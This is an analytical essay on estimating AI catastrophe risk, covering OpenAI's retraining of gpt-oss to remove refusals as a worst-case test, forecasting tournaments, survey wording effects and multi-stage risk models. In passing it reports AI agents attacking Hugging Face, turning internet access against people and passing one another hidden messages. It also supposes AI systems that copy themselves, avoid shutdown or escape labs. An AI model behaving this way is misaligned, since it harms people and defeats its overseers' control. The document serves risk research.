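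The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so participants in the trial had an easier time than someone starting from nothing. But the participants had only four hours of training in how to use the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. Newer models and more practiced users might do better. Hong and colleagues warned that their result might not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

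### An upper bound for a model that anyone can download

In 2025, before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate a worst case. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, and the developer can't take it back. Testing only the release version would therefore not have shown what a determined attacker could turn it into.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the attacker's role and retrained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, who couldn't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. On OpenAI's own tests, the retrained model was generally weaker than o3, a model already in use that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High"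 level of danger. On outside biology tests, it performed about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level, and OpenAI released gpt-oss.

The study applies a worst-case standard to a decision about release. If the model stays below the danger level even after a skilled and wealthy attacker has worked on it, it should also stay below that level when attackers have less skill or money. OpenAI then doesn't need to know how many attackers there are or what they want, the part of the calculation people know least about.

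That advantage exists only when the bound is low. Suppose instead that retraining had given a skilled team a 5 percent chance of carrying out a serious attack, and that one such team tries every 20 years. (Both figures are invented.) The yearly chance of a successful attack would be about

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. A newspaper that reported the 5 percent as the risk from releasing the model would be repeating the mistake that people made with the 65,000 deaths from swine flu. A high upper bound means that someone has to estimate how many people will try.

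The upper bound may also be too low, because Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on one kind of training. An attacker might find a better one or combine the model with tools that didn't exist in 2025. Their tests were proxies for real attacks, which may be harder or easier. The company also wanted to release the model, although the comparison was biased against release in one respect. The researchers did not retrain the rival open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download.

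### Surprises in both directions

The incidents of 2026 are easier to remember than the warnings about failures that didn't happen, because the incidents had names, victims and long reports. So several striking cases in which a warning proved correct can't show how accurate the warnings were overall.

A general warning also has many chances to come true. Anyone who predicted that AI agents would one day escape a test environment, cheat, conspire or steal passwords could claim the Hugging Face attack as a success. To judge such predictions fairly, we would need to know what people wrote down before July 2026, how likely they thought each failure was, and which of their other predictions were wrong. Such records are hard to find for predictions about rogue agents.

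The survey that accompanied the biology trial collected specific forecasts that researchers could check, and the forecasters expected too much from AI. One survey about one trial can't establish that experts generally exaggerate AI's dangers. Hong and colleagues also cite research in which forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments in social science, so people may expect most interventions to work better than they do.

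People who think about AI failures for a living underestimated what the agents would do. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post by one of the three people who investigated the attack for METR, called it a major warning shot. AISI admitted that it had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people, and that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved. In May, OpenAI's staff saw agents leaving one another messages, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize what the messages meant. If imagining failures had inflated these people's estimates of this risk, they should have been better prepared for it.

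That isn't a fair sample either, because people rarely write long reports about results that didn't surprise them. The biology result partly avoided this problem because Hong and colleagues publicly registered their trial and its main measure before the participants started work, which made it harder for a disappointing result to go unreported.

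## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and the accuracy of those who make them

AI experts give much higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than superforecasters do. The two groups have been about equally accurate on the questions that researchers can already check, and both underestimated AI progress, so the gap doesn't show that the experts exaggerate. The probabilities are also unstable. When researchers changed how they asked the public about extinction from AI, the typical answer fell by a factor of 600,000.

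### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, most of whom studied AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons or climate change. Participants gave their forecasts privately, then argued in teams and revised them. Those whose teammates found their explanations most useful won cash prizes.

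The organizers also set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. A bonus for being right about 2100 would come too late to be a useful incentive, so on the long-run questions the organizers also asked participants to predict what the superforecasters and the other experts would say.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the main results in 2023. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed them in the podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

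| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and months of discussion did little to change that. In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 6 percent and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 percent. By October the gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters had also lowered their estimate, moving further from the experts' original position. Karger was reluctant to attribute even the experts' change to persuasion, because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time.

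Some of the arguments made no progress. An expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of extinction risk, for example, and a superforecaster would ask why anyone should trust one philosopher. Participants who commented on the announcement also blamed the format. One said that replies to his notes often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten the subject. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

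People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This could be because they are inclined to expect the worst about everything, or because they share a belief that bears on all three dangers, for example that governments respond badly to emergencies.

### Who was more accurate

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change, or one predicting that current trends would continue.

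The participants most worried about long-run dangers were about as accurate on short-run questions as the rest. The institute compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their estimates of several long-run risks, and every correlation was close to zero. These results don't support the idea that worriers are worse forecasters in general, but the tournament isn't a strong test of it, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

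Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
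| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent, since they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. If we treat them as a single surprise, the evidence may favor the experts' view of AI progress by about 4 to 1, rather than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the ratios between the two columns as if the results were independent.

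Climate experts were further off than superforecasters about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts were also further off about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. AI experts and climate experts both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI and wrong for climate technology.

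The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that it surveys repeatedly. After one round, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent test results that the typical expert was still substantially underestimating progress. In June 2026, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, so superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts.

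### Fast progress and catastrophe are different forecasts

Someone can be right about how fast AI improves and wrong about whether it will kill people. The chance of a catastrophe caused by very powerful AI is

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if there is powerful AI).

Mathematics test scores are evidence mostly about the first factor, whereas the disagreement in a follow-up to the tournament was almost entirely about the second.

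*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. Over eight weeks in 2023, the participants read, argued and held video calls. The typical skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the typical worried participant for 31. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from 25 percent to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent.

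Yet both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at the thinking required in more than 95 percent of economically important fields. The skeptics put this at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. If we assume that a catastrophe would need AI of this kind, the median estimates imply that its chance, once such AI exists, is roughly

0.20 / 0.88 ≈ 23 percent for the worried group and
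0.0012 / 0.90 ≈ 0.13 percent for the skeptics.

If the skeptics became certain that powerful AI was coming this century, their estimate of catastrophe would therefore rise only from 0.12 to 0.13 percent. This calculation understates the importance of timing. The worried group gave 2045 as the date when AI would displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, and the skeptics gave 2450. Over the next thousand years, the worried group saw a 40 percent chance of a broader set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, and the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance. A skeptic who came to think that AI would take control centuries earlier might have to move much of that later risk into this century. Faster progress is therefore some evidence for the worried group's view, but how much depends on whether the skeptics think the danger comes from AI's abilities or from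 something that takes longer, such as a gradual transfer of power.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar organization, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would reduce the typical gap between a worried participant and a skeptic from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average. The average reduction is small partly because the skeptics gave such a finding only about a 1 percent chance. The finding would raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe tenfold, to about 1 percent. The skeptics said demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theoretical arguments would, so it would be worth asking the same people again now that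 AI agents have attacked Hugging Face.

The worried group gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, while the skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. This looks a little like the difference between a security professional, who reasons from how a system could fail, and an insurer, who starts from past losses. The difference doesn't show which group is right, because base rates are a good guide when the future resembles the past, and the groups disagreed about whether it would.

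### Forecasts that nobody can check

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within about two years. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and nobody knows which short-run events indicate the long-run outcome.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published paper on the tournament, gives the best evidence that some worried people exaggerate. Participants strongly concerned about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong.

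A sincere and careful person could produce the same pattern of forecasts. If AI's abilities grow exponentially, the early years may look much the same whether or not disaster follows, as Karger pointed out in the interview. Misjudging other people's opinions is an error about people, not about AI. The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of every risk. However, someone with a typical opinion can predict the group well by assuming that others agree with him, and typical opinions can be wrong.

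Some successful forecasters are also more worried than the superforecasters in the tournament. One reader of the institute's announcement gave as examples the forecasting group Samotsvety, the prediction website Metaculus and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, which had all done well in another contest. He admitted that the sample was very small and that he might have noticed these cases because he shared their views.

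The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may eventually provide better evidence. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 round with questions about a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, smaller harms from AI, and losses from cybercrime. Researchers will be able to check forecasts of the smaller harms within a few years. Those forecasts are closer to the subject of the dispute than mathematics scores are, although someone could predict cybercrime well and still be wrong about extinction.

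### How the question changes the answer

The institute also asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 2 percent, between the experts' figure and the superforecasters'. The researchers then gave people from the same sample some examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president, and asked for the risk in the form "1 in X". The median answer in that format was 1 in 30 million.

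In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance that everyone dies corresponds to an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government could justify enormous precautions with the first estimate but hardly any with the second.

The drop doesn't prove that the second answer was better, because the researchers had changed both the examples and the form of the answer. When they repeated the survey without the least likely examples, several people chose the smallest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction from AI was very unlikely. Others may give a much larger number and mean the same thing. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15 percent.

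Examples can improve a forecast when somebody knows the answer. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct figure of around 1 in 50,000. But this was only one person answering one question. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, who are more used to thinking about probabilities and probably less easily swayed by examples. The effect on the public was a factor of 600,000, so even a much smaller effect on these groups could be large.

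The wording of survey questions also affects AI researchers' estimates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them. Some estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 percent. Others estimated the chance that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10 percent. The second chance can't be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause such a disaster.

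The difference may be less dramatic than it looks, because people often answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, and the median can double when a modest share of them change their answers. The same survey had a larger inconsistency about dates. The researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to fully automate every occupation only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 69-year gap is hard to explain.

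### Counting stages and counting routes

How a forecaster breaks down the problem can also change the answer. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. He divided the path to catastrophe into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Probability |
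|---|---|
| People become able to build capable, strategic AI systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

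Multiplying the six gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Small changes in the stage probabilities are enough to produce such an increase. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the overall estimate from 5 percent to 12 percent.

Yudkowsky calls the typical error in such calculations the multiple-stage fallacy. People can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because they hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 1. They also forget how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened, and they leave out other routes to the same result.

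His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver described six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. With a 50 percent chance at each, Trump's overall chance was 0.5^6, or about 2 percent. But a candidate who has cleared several hurdles is probably stronger than he first appeared. With chances of 50, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90 percent, the result would have been about 20 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on the chances assigned to the later hurdles. Trump won the nomination, though that doesn't prove the 2 percent estimate was wrong.

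Now suppose that someone estimates the same AI catastrophe by listing ways it could begin. Power-seeking systems might escape from a company's laboratory, from a military project, from a criminal group or from a university. They might gain control of an economy that depends on them, or a government might hand them authority in a crisis. If each route has an independent 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

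1 − 0.95^6 ≈ 0.26.

This is five times the answer from the stages. To get 5 percent from this list, the forecaster would have to give each route just under 0.9 percent, and people who think about such things only occasionally can hardly tell 0.9 percent from 5. Another weakness of the list is that the routes aren't independent. If one method of making AI safe would block all six, and its failure would open all six, the total could be as low as 5 percent.

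Both calculations would give the same answer if the probabilities were correct and the forecaster allowed for how the parts depend on one another. In practice, people tend to assign too low a probability to each stage and too high a probability to each route, the second of which support theory explains. People who worry about AI can therefore raise their estimates by listing routes, and skeptics can lower theirs by dividing the path to catastrophe into stages. A forecaster who gets 5 percent from one method and 26 percent from the other can conclude that some of her numbers are wrong.

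### Who becomes an expert

People who study AI disasters, like security professionals, may have been worried before they chose the work. Suppose that among 1,000 computer scientists, 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and 900 put it at 1 percent. Half of the worried ones and 2 percent of the others go into AI safety, while 5 percent of the worried and 20 percent of the others take jobs building AI. (These figures are invented.) The average estimate would be

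The weighted average is (50 × 20 + 18 × 1) / 68 ≈ 15 percent among the safety researchers and (5 × 20 + 180 × 1) / 185 ≈ 1.5 percent among the builders.

Safety researchers would then be ten times as worried as builders even if neither job had changed anyone's opinion. A reporter who asked only the safety researchers would hear 15 percent, although the average across all 1,000 computer scientists is 2.9 percent. Neither group is necessarily wrong, since people in both may have read the arguments carefully and chosen their work according to whether they found them convincing.

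The tournament shows signs of such selection. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. The worried participants in the later project came through the same movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the research. That was reasonable for a study of disagreement, but it means the worried group's 20 percent does not represent the opinion of AI experts in general.

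Selection may also have narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Karger thought that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so those who joined may have been more worried than superforecasters usually are.

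Another reader of the announcement suspected that personality mattered, because experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are probably unusually open to strange ideas. He suggested giving participants personality tests and recruiting a comparison group of academics from unrelated fields.

### Security professionals

None of these studies compared security professionals with other people. The tournament and its follow-ups grouped people by field, forecasting record or opinion of AI, and AI Impacts surveyed people who publish research on AI. These groups don't separate people by security experience, since an AI expert may have none and a superforecaster may work in computer security. The studies therefore did not directly test the central claim about the security mindset, that a habit of looking for failures leads people to overestimate the chance of an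 AI catastrophe.

Worried people may choose security work, so a survey of professionals would be weak evidence that the work itself raises their estimates of catastrophe. It would be more useful to follow students through a security course like the one at the University of Washington. Before and after the course, researchers could ask them for estimates of an AI catastrophe and for forecasts of ordinary security breaches that could soon be checked. Students taking a different computing course would answer the same questions. If only the security students' estimates of catastrophe rose, the training would be the likely cause. If their forecasts of breaches also became less accurate, that would be evidence that worst-case thinking distorts judgment.
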